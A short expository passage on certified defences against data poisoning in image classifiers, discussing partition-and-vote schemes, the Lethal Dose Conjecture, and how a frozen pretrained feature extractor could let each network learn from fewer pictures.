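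Better voting may not improve the guarantee much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network learns from as few examples as possible. The conjecture is unproved, but it suggests that a stronger guarantee would come from networks that need less data. With a frozen public extractor, a new last layer can learn from a few hundred pictures. If 250 per network were enough, 50,000 pictures would make 200 parts, and a unanimous vote would be safe from up to 100 inserted poisons. That guarantee would cover poisons in the victim's own training pictures, but not in the data that trained the extractor.
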